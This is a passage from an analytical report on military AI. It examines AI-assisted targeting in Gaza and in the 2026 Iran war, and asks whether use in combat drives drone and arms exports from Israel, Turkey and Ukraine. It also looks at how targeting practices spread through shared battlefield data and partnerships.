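The dates help to separate the two causes. Kingsley reports that the order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per strike went out at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported decision to rely on Lavender. On 10 October an Israeli jet bombed a house where Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, was visiting his family. His brother said that the strike killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby. When Israel bombed al-Najjar's home in 2014, it first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile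 on the roof, and nobody died. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it hardly needed AI to identify him. The missing warning and the higher limit on civilian deaths explain the difference in death tolls much better than AI does.

The number of targets is further evidence that the software did not raise the pace of attacks by itself. By +972's figures, Israel attacked about 190 targets a day in Gaza in 2012, before Habsora existed, and about 136 a day in 2021, when it was already in use. In the first 35 days of the new war, Israel attacked about 430 a day.

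AI-assisted target selection may have kept the campaign going. The air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. +972's sources said that in 2014 and 2021 it had run out of worthwhile targets within a few weeks. In this war, AI refilled the list fast enough for bombing to continue without a break, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. All Israel News, citing the same investigation, reported that some people familiar with the IDF's practices argued that automation also made it easier to accept more civilian deaths, because it produced so many low-level targets. Permission to attack every junior fighter has little effect if an army can find only a few hundred of them.

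Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany have developed a more general version of this worry. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back simply because they couldn't find or process more targets. If software removes that limit, destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. One remedy they discuss is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky concedes that this might encourage fighters to hide among more civilians. It would also give armies a reason to deny using software in a strike.

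He leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software. Gaza gives some reason to doubt that it would. The IDF said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days of the war were "power targets", a category that +972 says includes high-rises, universities and banks. Intelligence sources said these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Habsora reportedly suggests power targets too, but an army can identify high-rises without it.

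### The case that the tools make attacks more accurate

The IDF says its tools reduce mistakes because analysts can see more of the relevant intelligence at once. In a statement to The Washington Post, quoted by Ynetnews, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". They could well reduce mistakes, since a tool that brings all the records together might show an analyst that a phone has changed hands, which he would have missed while searching separate files.

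According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. This check can greatly reduce errors. If the software and the analyst each wrongly flagged one civilian building in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the analyst sees the software's answer first or relies on the same faulty phone records, and it disappears if the analyst doesn't make a separate assessment.

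Some legal scholars think the critics have exaggerated. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024) argues that talk of a "data-driven factory" for assassinations partly reflects misunderstandings of how armed forces work. A suggested target is indeed several decisions away from an air strike. RUSI's later article accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel used it more for speed than accuracy.

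Settling this would require comparing error rates for the same kind of target with and without the software. The IDF's public account gives neither rate. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the army may not know the rates either. Even perfect identification would not have protected fighters' families while the rules allowed officers to put up to 20 civilians at risk in a strike.

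### Commercial cloud and AI services

The IDF also bought computing services from American technology companies. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft cut Unit 8200 off from some of its cloud services in September 2025, after the magazine revealed that the unit was storing millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Ynetnews reports in *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* that Google sold the IDF AI tools after 7 October. Google employees had protested against Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired more than 50 of them.

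Microsoft's decision had practical consequences for a military intelligence unit, unlike most diplomatic statements about military AI. But it concerned storing phone calls, not how officers approved strikes, and another supplier could offer the same storage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that companies have their own responsibility to avoid contributing to abuses and should investigate more carefully when they sell to armed forces at war.

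### A person approved every strike

Even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would not prohibit the practice that officers described to +972, because a person approved each strike. An army could comply fully while its officers spent 20 seconds on each name. States have begun to discuss decision-support software separately at the UN, but most treaty proposals cover only autonomous weapons.

That is twice as long as the Iranian air-defence crew had in 2020, but striking a man asleep at home does not usually require a decision within seconds. Human Rights Watch argues that an army may not use time pressure it created itself to excuse skipping precautions. It fears that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states get used to treating a probability as a legal judgement, and it wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI.

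| Question | Gaza |
|---|---|
| Was the use repeated? | Yes for the software; several officers describe approval with almost no checking, but only in some units and mostly early in the war |
| Did the user justify it publicly? | The IDF defends the tools as lawful and denies that minimal checking was its policy |
| Did other states protest? | American officers privately criticised the civilian-presence model; no clear public protest by a government about the software's role |
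| Did others imitate it? | The United States used comparable software against Iran in 2026, which does not by itself show imitation |
| Did anyone write it into rules? | IDF procedures require independent checks; the order of 7 October wrote a higher limit on civilian deaths into its rules |

The IDF's denials help preserve the principle that an analyst must examine each target, much as Turkey's denials did in the case of the Kargu-2. Nobody in authority has defended a 20-second check as good enough. By contrast, the IDF acknowledges that it changed its rules on how many civilian deaths to allow, and defends the change as a lawful response to an unprecedented war. From November 2023 it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but the new limit was still well above the usual one in earlier wars.

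## Whether use in battle raises export demand

Arms makers call a weapon "combat-proven" if it has worked in a war. Israel, Turkey and Ukraine all advertise weapons this way, and all signed large export deals during or after their recent wars. If use in battle attracts buyers, sales could spread one army's practices to dozens of others. But the deals may have other causes, since many governments were rearming in the same years, Turkish drones were cheap, and Israel and Ukraine loosened their export licensing. The published sales figures also contain almost nothing about AI.

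### What buyers learn from a war

An army learns little from a manufacturer's demonstration, because the manufacturer picks the weather, the target and whether anyone jams the signal. Combat is a harder test, because the enemy tries to make the weapon fail. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2023) quotes a Turkish industry representative who said of online videos of the Bayraktar TB2 hitting Russian tanks in Ukraine, "No fancy PR campaign could have had that impact."

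Suppose a buyer thinks a drone is equally likely to be good, hitting its target on 70 per cent of flights, or poor, hitting on 30 per cent. If a complete record of ten combat flights shows eight hits, the chance that the drone is good rises from 50 to more than 99 per cent. But buyers seldom see a complete record, because armies tend to publish only their successes, as Azerbaijan's did in 2020.

A good combat record also shows only how well a weapon works against similar enemies. The TB2's success against Armenia's old air defences is a poor guide to how it would do against modern ones. Ukraine's experience of shooting down Shahed drones is much more useful to the Gulf states, because Iran has attacked them with the same kind of drone.

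Use in battle can also raise sales by making the weapon better. Turkish companies told Crisis Group that they use customers' reports on heat, humidity and terrain to improve their drones. A buyer might choose the improved drone without caring which war the improvements came from.

Some buyers test weapons themselves instead of relying on the war record. The Pentagon ran its own trials before ordering small attack drones under Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme. Matviienko (2026) reports in *The Red Tape of Ukraine's Semi-Open Arms Exports* that two Ukrainian companies, SkyFall and UDD, came top in the first round. A third, General Cherry, did not do well enough to win an order. Ukraine's reputation may have helped all three get considered, but it didn't decide the result.

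### Israel's record contracts

Israeli companies signed export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The yearly totals come from *Israel Defense Exports Update*, a set of slides from SIBAT, the ministry's export agency. They count contracts that companies report signing, not weapons delivered.

| Year | Signed contracts ($ million) | Change on previous year |
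|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,552 | +17% |
| 2021 | 11,433 | +34% |
| 2022 | 12,546 | +10% |
| 2023 | 13,073 | +4% |
| 2024 | 14,795 | +13% |
| 2025 | 19,222 | +30% |

The total grew from 8,552 in 2020 to 13,073 in 2023, a compound rate of about 15 per cent a year, and then by 21 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. This faster growth looks like evidence that the war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, increased demand.

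However, the result depends heavily on the dividing year. If the comparison divides at 2022 instead of 2023, the two rates swap, with sales growing 21 per cent a year before and 15 per cent after. Dividing at 2023 is fairer because the war took up only the last twelve weeks of that year, but a strong effect should not reverse when the line moves by one year. If sales had kept growing at 15 per cent after 2023, they would have reached about $17.3 billion in 2025. That is only $1.9 billion below the actual figure, and factors other than the war could also explain the difference.

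A single contract can be larger than that. Germany bought Arrow 3, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, for about $3.5 billion. Globes' *Israel's defense exports hit new record* (2026) credits this sale for the jump in Europe's share of Israeli contracts to 54 per cent in 2024. Without it, the 2024 total would have been 14 per cent lower than the year before instead of 13 per cent higher. Germany committed to the purchase in September 2023, before the war in Gaza and before Israel had used Arrow 3 in combat, so the sale can't have been a response to either.

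The growth in 2025 came mostly from a less famous category. Breaking Defense's *Israel’s defense exports reach record $19 billion in 2025* gives the shares for both years, which convert into these approximate amounts:

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 48%, $7.1bn | 29%, $5.6bn | −$1.5bn |
| Observation and optronics | 6%, $0.9bn | 22%, $4.2bn | +$3.3bn |
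| Radar and electronic warfare | 10%, $1.5bn | 11%, $2.1bn | +$0.6bn |
| Drones | 1%, $0.1bn | 4%, $0.8bn | +$0.6bn |

Optronics, such as cameras and thermal sights, accounted for about three quarters of the year's growth, possibly because of a few very large contracts. Contracts for air defence, the category with the most publicised combat record, fell in value in the year when Israel's defences faced Iranian missiles. The fall does not prove that buyers were unimpressed, because large contracts take a long time to negotiate and the Arrow 3 sale had inflated the 2024 figure.

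None of the categories covers AI targeting software alone. A program like Habsora would probably belong under command and communication systems (7 per cent) or under intelligence, information and cyber systems (2 per cent). The two categories together came to about $1.7 billion, but they also include radios and much else. A rifle sight that recognises targets could count as optronics. These figures therefore cannot show whether the war in Gaza created any foreign demand for the software Israel used there.

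Ministry officials gave different explanations for the rise in export contracts. Israel Katz, the defence minister, saw "a clear and unmistakable thread" from the battlefield to the export figures. Amir Baram, the ministry's director general, also credited a reform that had reduced regulation and opened new markets. Yair Kulas, the head of SIBAT, said that many countries had increased their defence budgets. Katz's explanation reflects well on the armed forces, and Baram's on his own ministry. Turkish exports give some support to Kulas's explanation, since they rose by about 40 per cent in 2025 although Turkey was not fighting a war on the scale of Israel's. The comparison is rough, because the Turkish figure counts exports and the Israeli one counts new contracts.

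Kulas also told Globes that Israel was no longer the only country with the combat-proven label, since Ukraine now had it too. The label should be worth less to each seller as more acquire it.

### Turkey and the price of a TB2

Baykar found foreign buyers for the TB2 before it became famous for its use in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Qatar reportedly ordered it in 2018, and Turkey delivered it to Ukraine in 2019. These customers had some evidence of its performance, because the Turkish armed forces had flown it since 2014.

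Many more buyers came afterwards. By early 2026, Baykar had signed TB2 export agreements with 36 countries, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar maintains leadership in global UCAV exports* (2026). Most of that growth had happened by December 2023, when Baykar said it had exported armed drones to 33 countries. Just over two years later, it had agreements with 37 countries for all its models.

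The sales figures are less consistent. Baykar reports exports of $1.8 billion in both 2023 and 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025. *Turkey's Drone Industry at a Strategic Crossroads* (Eralp, 2026) gives $1.2 billion for 2023, in which case exports would have grown by 50 per cent in 2024 instead of staying flat. Turkey's trade minister put the whole country's drone exports in 2025 at $2.1 billion, less than Baykar reports for itself alone. The company may be counting items, such as munitions, that the government puts in another category.

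Price is a rival explanation. A TB2 costs around $5 million and an American MQ-9 Reaper about $20 million, according to Crisis Group, so an air force could buy and lose three TB2s for less than the price of one Reaper. Turkish companies also share more technical know-how than their competitors, and some send staff to train customers for a year or longer.

Turkey also attaches few political conditions to its sales. Eralp argues that this attracts authoritarian governments and those under Western embargoes. Turkish officials reject the criticism. They told Crisis Group that several government bodies review each sale and that the contracts forbid attacks on civilians.

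African drone acquisitions can be used to compare suppliers with different combat records and rules. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a dataset of 1,959 drones that 34 African countries acquired between 1980 and 2026.

| Supplier | Drones recorded | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| China | 587 | 20 countries |
| Israel | 325 | 176 of them to Morocco |
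| Turkey | 291 | Includes 143 TB2s in 11 countries |
| United States | 247 | Only 29 since 2020 |

China supplied twice as many drones as Turkey, and the dataset's summary links its sales to the lack of human rights conditions, not to success in any particular war. American sales almost stopped after 2020 because of export controls and political constraints, just as Turkish sales were growing. Ethiopia bought 136 drones of 21 types from China, Turkey, Iran, Russia and Serbia around the time of the Tigray war, which suggests that a government in urgent need of drones will buy whatever is available.

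The timing of purchases also fits poorly with the idea that fame in combat raises demand. African countries acquired 237 drones in 2020, the second-highest total of any year. The TB2 became famous during that year, so buyers probably agreed to most of these purchases too early for its fame to have influenced them. However, the dataset counts small surveillance drones and large armed ones equally, and Turkey entered the market late, so the totals are a poor measure of military value or current popularity.

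The TB2's fame from combat probably did help sales. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could have kept buying cheaper Chinese drones, but Crisis Group reports that both seem to see Turkish ones as an upgrade. A Turkish analyst said the TB2's performance in Syria showed buyers that it could work even where Russia controlled the air. Most likely, the wars led many governments to consider the TB2, and its price and easy terms then persuaded them to buy it. Diplomacy also helped in some cases, as the Saudi and Emirati purchases came while Turkey was repairing its relations with both countries. Russia's invasion of Ukraine frightened its neighbours into ordering more drones, which would have raised sales even if no TB2 had flown there.

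A pilot chooses the TB2's targets, so the drone's popularity is not evidence of demand for autonomous weapons. Sales of the Kargu are a better test. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026) reports that STM agreed in January to sell Kargus to an unnamed country in both the EU and NATO. The UN Panel's claim about Libya evidently did not prevent this agreement. But STM has not disclosed whether the customer's drones will be able to choose their own targets, or whether events in Libya influenced the purchase.

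### Ukraine's demand without exports

Ukraine exported almost no weapons in the first four years of the full-scale war, although its drones were probably the most heavily tested in the world. The law never banned exports, but according to Matviienko, the commission that had to approve each sale either did not meet or rejected every application, because the government wanted to keep weapons for its own soldiers. Export totals from these years therefore don't measure foreign demand.

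Pressure to change this came largely from the manufacturers. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026) cites a defence ministry estimate that they could produce about $50 billion of equipment in 2026, while the state would buy no more than $13 billion. In October 2025, 51 per cent of drone manufacturers were considering moving production abroad. The manufacturers wanted foreign customers whether or not the war had made their products attractive.

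The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme offers Ukrainian drone makers much higher prices than they get at home. *Why Ukraine's fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Ukrainian army unit contracted to buy FPV drones for about $513 each, while the programme set a price of $4,500 for a drone with similar key specifications. A foreign buyer could pay several times the Ukrainian price and still spend less than the programme does. Such a buyer might choose the drone for its low price rather than its use in battle.

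The commission resumed work in February 2026, and Reuters' *Ukrainian arms producers receive first wartime export licences, Kyiv says* (2026) reported the first licences that month. The commission approved most of the first 40 applications. *Ukraine Could Export Billions in Military Goods in 2026* (Kohanets, 2026) reported an official's view that sales could reach several billion dollars during the year, a forecast based on permissions and possible contracts rather than money earned. Matviienko found that until April the government had approved only joint production projects and no direct sales of finished weapons.

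Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine’s Drone Economy*, a consultancy report, dates the formal opening of Ukrainian arms exports to 27 April 2026. A company later received a permit for finished combat drones, which it called the first known permit to export such drones for the US military in a statement carried by prm.ua. A broader arrangement with the United States was still in draft in May. C4ISRNET's *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026) describes a memorandum that would bring Ukrainian drone technology into joint ventures in the United States.

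### What the Drone Deals contain

A Drone Deal is a ten-year agreement between Ukraine and another government that can combine weapons, joint production, training and technical advice. *Drone Deal*, from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, lists the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as the first signatories. The council announced on 2 July 2026 that Ukraine had signed six of these agreements and that more than 20 other states were considering one. These numbers measure interest, since a framework agreement is not an order for a particular number of drones.

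The Gulf states signed agreements with Ukraine in 2026, while Iran was attacking them with missiles and drones. A Patriot interceptor costs $2–3 million and a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a defender can spend 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukrainian interceptor drones are dozens of times cheaper than Patriots, and Ukraine knows how to combine them with microphones and mobile gun teams. According to The Soufan Center's *Global Demand for Ukraine’s Drone and Counterdrone Expertise and Technology* (2026), the Gulf states wanted to learn this system and agreed to supply oil, diesel and interceptor missiles in return.

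The Gulf states' purchases from Ukraine are the best evidence that use in battle raises demand. The Gulf states faced the same weapon as Ukraine, and no other seller had as much experience against it. But the Iran war both created the need and drew attention to the Ukrainian solution. Without that war, the Gulf states might not have bought anything, despite Ukraine's record.

Demand for interceptor drones is different from demand for autonomous weapons. An interceptor attacks other drones, which have nobody on board, and its operator may steer it for most or all of the flight. A Gulf state that buys one has shown that it wants cheap air defence, but not that it wants software to choose human targets, or even that it cares how much of the flight is automatic.

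Ukrainian sellers mostly advertise their weapons as tested in combat, rather than as autonomous. *What Is the Drone Deal?*, by Kabachynskyi in the state-backed UNITED24 Media, promotes interceptors, electronic warfare, naval drones and missiles as proven in combat, but does not mention weapons that choose their own targets. *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported some earlier interest in navigation software, which helps a drone find its way when the enemy is jamming it. A person can still choose the target when a drone uses this kind of automation.

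Autonomy could still spread with the interceptors. A buyer that never asked for onboard terminal guidance may receive it as a standard part of the drone and train its crews to rely on it. The buyer's engineers could later put similar software into a drone that attacks people. This spread would fit Bode and Huelss's account of norms that develop through practical choices, but it would be a side effect of the sale rather than the reason for it.

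### Ukraine's export rules as they stand

On 1 July 2026 the Ukrainian government approved a faster procedure for countries with Drone Deals, promising export permits within 30 days instead of 90. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) explains that eligible sales no longer need the commission's review. The foreign ministry draws up the list of eligible countries every quarter, and the defence ministry keeps a list of products too important to export.

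*The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out the conditions. The importing state must provide guarantees, and nobody may pass the equipment to a third country without Ukraine's written permission. Ukraine may refuse a permit if its own forces plan to buy the goods, unless the manufacturer can guarantee to supply both. It may suspend a permit if the manufacturer fails to deliver to Ukrainian forces first. The rules are mainly meant to keep technology away from Russia and weapons available at the front. The ministry's summary includes no condition on how much control the buyer's operators must have over a strike.

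By late September, the fast track had not produced a single permit. Laichter reports that the government had not finished the list of countries or the list of critical products, so manufacturers did not know what they could sell or to whom. LB.ua's *What is happening with the Drone Deal and when will the fast track start* (2026) adds that the commission, which still handles ordinary applications, stopped work for more than a month during the summer because of a change of leadership. President Zelenskyy approved the commission's new members in October, according to a later LB.ua report.

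Exporters must also pay the state 20 per cent of the value of finished products and 30 per cent of the value of components. Anastasiia Mishkina, who runs an industry association, gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine and competes with a Chinese one selling for $150. If the Ukrainian company matches that price, it keeps $105 after the charge and loses $15 on each sale. Combat experience would help this company only if customers were willing to pay extra for it.

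Four manufacturers interviewed for *Government expands arms export opportunities* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor, had not used the new procedure. They talked more about joint factories abroad, which could supply the Ukrainian army from beyond the reach of Russian missiles. One manufacturer, Frontline Robotics, described the European market as 27 separate markets, each with its own regulations and certification requirements. Even a drone with a NATO stock number and years of use at the front has to meet these rules.

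The war could also disrupt the exports it helped to create. Grey Dynamics points out that heavier fighting would lead Ukraine to keep more weapons and engineers at home, while a ceasefire would end the constant testing that makes its products attractive. Ukraine's arms industry may therefore lose its main advantage well before a customer's ten-year agreement ends.

### Embargoes and cancelled orders

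A seller can also lose business when its weapons are used in battle. From 2020, Canada kept its cameras and targeting sensors off the TB2 over the drone's use in Nagorno-Karabakh. Eralp reports that these restrictions disrupted production. Turkey responded by making more parts at home and finding other suppliers, and Crisis Group concludes that each round of sanctions seems to have strengthened Turkish industry. The embargo therefore probably made the next one less effective.

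In 2022 international media reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians. Ethiopia and Turkey denied it, but a Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey had briefly suspended exports to Ethiopia in the face of American criticism. Serbia abandoned plans to buy Turkish drones in 2023 because it was angry that Turkey had sold TB2s to Kosovo, not because of the drone's combat record.

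Spain cancelled contracts for Israeli-designed weapons in 2025 over the war in Gaza, including one for rocket launchers worth about €700 million. Losing the rocket launcher contract was serious for the companies involved, but it was worth only about 4 per cent of Israel's export contracts that year. Israel's contracts with European buyers fell from about $8.0 billion in 2024 to $6.9 billion in 2025. Boycotts may explain some of that fall, but the 2024 figure included the Arrow 3 sale, which could explain all of it. The 2025 figure was still about 50 per cent higher than in 2023.

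These governments objected to civilian deaths or to who was getting the weapons. None refused a weapon on the grounds that software chose its targets. Embargoes therefore show that the conduct of a war can drive away some customers, but they show little about attitudes to military AI. Counting embargoes may also understate lost sales, because a government can quietly leave a seller off its list before there is any contract to cancel.

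### How to isolate the effect

None of these export figures isolates the effect of combat use. A better study would track orders for two similar weapons, only one of which has been used in a war, for several years before and after that use. If annual orders rose from 10 to 30 for the weapon used in the war and from 10 to 22 for the other, general rearmament would probably account for 12 of the first weapon's 20 extra orders. The estimated effect of combat use would be the remaining 8 orders a year.

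The comparison would have to account for price, delivery times, export rules and the threats that buyers face. It should count requests and bids as well as signed contracts, since a study of contracts alone would have found no demand for Ukrainian drones before 2026. Armies tend to take their best weapons to war, which would exaggerate the effect of battle use on demand. Checking whether the two weapons sold equally well before the war would reduce that problem but not remove it.

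Measuring demand for AI would require a narrower comparison, ideally between sales of the same drone with and without an optional targeting module. If more customers bought the module after reports of its success in Ukraine, including customers who do not expect jamming, its combat record would probably be part of the reason. The contracts would also show whether those customers wanted the drone to select targets itself or required a person to confirm each one.

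## How wartime practices reach other armed forces without a sale

An army can adopt another army's methods without buying its weapons. It can train software on the other army's footage, invite that army's soldiers to teach, or take apart a recovered drone.

An army can copy a device without adopting the procedure another army uses to approve attacks with it. If it copies a drone that can lock on to a vehicle, it still has to decide who may choose the vehicle, what that person must see first and who can call off the attack. Two armies could use identical drones, one attacking after half an hour of checking and the other after ten seconds. Only the procedure directly affects human control, and there is much less evidence that procedures have spread than that devices have.

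### Ukraine opens its battlefield data

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let partners train AI models for drones on its combat footage. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called the scheme an "experimental project", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). In the Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the aim was to increase autonomy so that drones could find targets faster and "help inform decisions on the battlefield".

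Partners train their models on a ministry platform, now called Avengers Labs, without direct access to sensitive military databases. Defense News' *Ukraine opens battlefield AI data to allies in world first move* (2026) quotes the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, as saying that the platform follows American government security standards and has a yearly outside audit. Foreign governments and companies had already asked for access.

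The platform holds 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence). At 30 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of video. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that a company called Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Most raw footage is of little use for training, though, so the smaller labelled set may be more useful.

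The ministry says a detector trained on the Avengers data finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, but does not give a false alarm rate. A detector could achieve the same published score while also marking many tractors as tanks.

Ukraine seems to want this sharing to last. A plan from its Ministry of Digital Transformation includes a centre, due by December 2026, for exchanging defence data within the country and abroad.

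### Does a rule on human control come with the data?

The defence ministry's publicised conditions concern security. Applicants cannot have owners or managers with Russian ties, own businesses in Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. The ministry's announcements don't mention a clause on human control, though there could be one in Cabinet Resolution No. 310, to which the ministry refers companies for the full terms.

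The August announcement also describes two of the most common uses for models trained on the data. One is onboard terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has picked. In the other, an unmanned system enters a set area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This second kind of system is an autonomous weapon system if its mission logic is to attack, but not if it only sends a picture to an operator.

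The same labelled picture of a tank can train software for either use, so using the data does not commit a partner to any particular level of human control. But the ministry presents both as ordinary uses of one product and says they "gradually reduce reliance on continuous manual control". A foreign engineer who reads this learns what Ukraine considers normal. This is close to the silent norm-making that Bode and Huelss describe.

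A licence would be a practical way for Ukraine to require that models trained on its platform go only into weapons whose operators confirm each target. Enforcing this would be hard, since Ukraine can monitor its own platform but not what a company later does with the finished model. Ukraine also has little incentive to try. Its Ministry of Defence states in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that the goal is to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front as quickly as possible, with the help of foreign companies.

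### Joint development with Britain

Britain became the first foreign government to get access, through an AI partnership that Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Zelenskyy signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

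A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry especially wanted technology that keeps working when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. The companies can't download the dataset, and Ukraine removes identifying details and delays its release to protect Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine had given allies training data before, but not access to the system for training models.

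In the UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent between the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, the leaders promise "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" use of military AI, along with safeguards for data, intellectual property and exports. The declaration is not legally binding and does not mention human control or the law of war. It provides for "joint assurance", which usually means testing whether a system is reliable enough to use. The declaration doesn't define the term, but joint assurance could grow into shared tests of what an operator must check before an attack.

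Burnham and Zelenskyy also said they would establish a model for developing and fielding military AI "that others can follow", and that they might extend the results to trusted allies. Governments seldom say so openly that they want to set a precedent. This one concerns how countries build military AI together, and each country would presumably keep its own rules for approving attacks.

The first projects have little to do with choosing targets. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects British bases from protesters and spies, and another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". That use, the most relevant to human control, was still only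 a possibility in late August 2026.

### Tested in Ukraine, used elsewhere

Foreign companies can also try out products in the war and take the results home. Ukraine runs a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes as a framework for trying weapons in combat. Skydio and Shield AI learned in much the same way when Ukrainian forces flew their drones against Russian jamming.

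The clearest case involving targeting software is Palantir, an American data company. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a data platform built on Palantir's software, where Ukrainian companies train models to detect and intercept drones. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI tools "already tested in Ukraine" for military planning and targeting. The UK Government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* says the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. Palantir also builds the main software for Project Maven, the American targeting programme.

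A company that supplies targeting software to several armies could spread procedures between them without anyone deciding that it should. The design of a screen determines whether an officer sees the original video or only a labelled box, and whether rejecting a target takes one click or a written explanation. If the company gives British officers the default settings that Ukrainian officers liked, the British also adopt part of the Ukrainian procedure. Norms could plausibly spread this way, but nobody has published the settings that would show whether they have.

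### Instructors and observers

Soldiers who teach are more likely than a dataset to pass on a procedure, because they demonstrate how they work. NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025 to study the war and turn its lessons into training. Ukrainian drone crews have also taken part in allied exercises. The Wall Street Journal reported that during Estonia's 2025 Hedgehog exercise, a team of about ten Ukrainians played the enemy and "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in about half a day.

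The other side probably learned from that score to hide its vehicles better. Outsiders cannot tell from it how the Ukrainians approved their strikes, or whether their hosts copied them. Lessons about surviving drone attacks are also easier to adopt than lessons about approving attacks, since an army can use camouflage nets without changing its rules of engagement.

### Captured drones and enemies that learn

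The American company SpektreWorks modelled its LUCAS attack drone on the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia had fired at Ukraine in large numbers. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, sent a squadron of LUCAS drones to the region in December 2025 and then used them against Iran.

The United States copied the airframe of a cheap, long-range one-way attack drone without needing Iran's or Russia's rules about what to hit with it.

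Copying is harder to show between two armies that fight each other every day. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten drones that used AI to identify targets attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If his account is right, the Ukrainians were testing both the drones and a procedure in which someone approved an area and the drones attacked whatever they found there.

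In July 2026, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia reportedly also chose its own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates both sides' work on drones with machine vision to at least mid-2023, and both had to overcome the same jamming. Russia therefore did not need to learn from the Ukrainian test, though it might have done so through wreckage or spies.

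### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. If AI-assisted targeting on the scale seen in Gaza was becoming normal, it was likely to recur in this war, and the United States did use it on that scale.

The main evidence is an 11 March video statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reported by DefenseScoop. He said American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran and confirmed that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he repeated at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that staff used AI every day and that "humans are always in the loop". Cooper did not name the software in these remarks, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* identifies Maven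 as a system that helped American forces select and reselect targets quickly.

| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American forces hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March | Cooper | How many of them AI helped to find |
| AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds | Cooper | Whether checking a target was one of those processes |
| People make the final decisions | Cooper, in March and April | How long they take and how often they say no |
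| Maven's speed let forces strike Iran without pause | Arms Control Association, on the view of US officials | How fast the campaign would have been without it |
| Officers may rely too much on the software | Arms Control Association, reporting observers' fears | Whether this led to any particular mistake |

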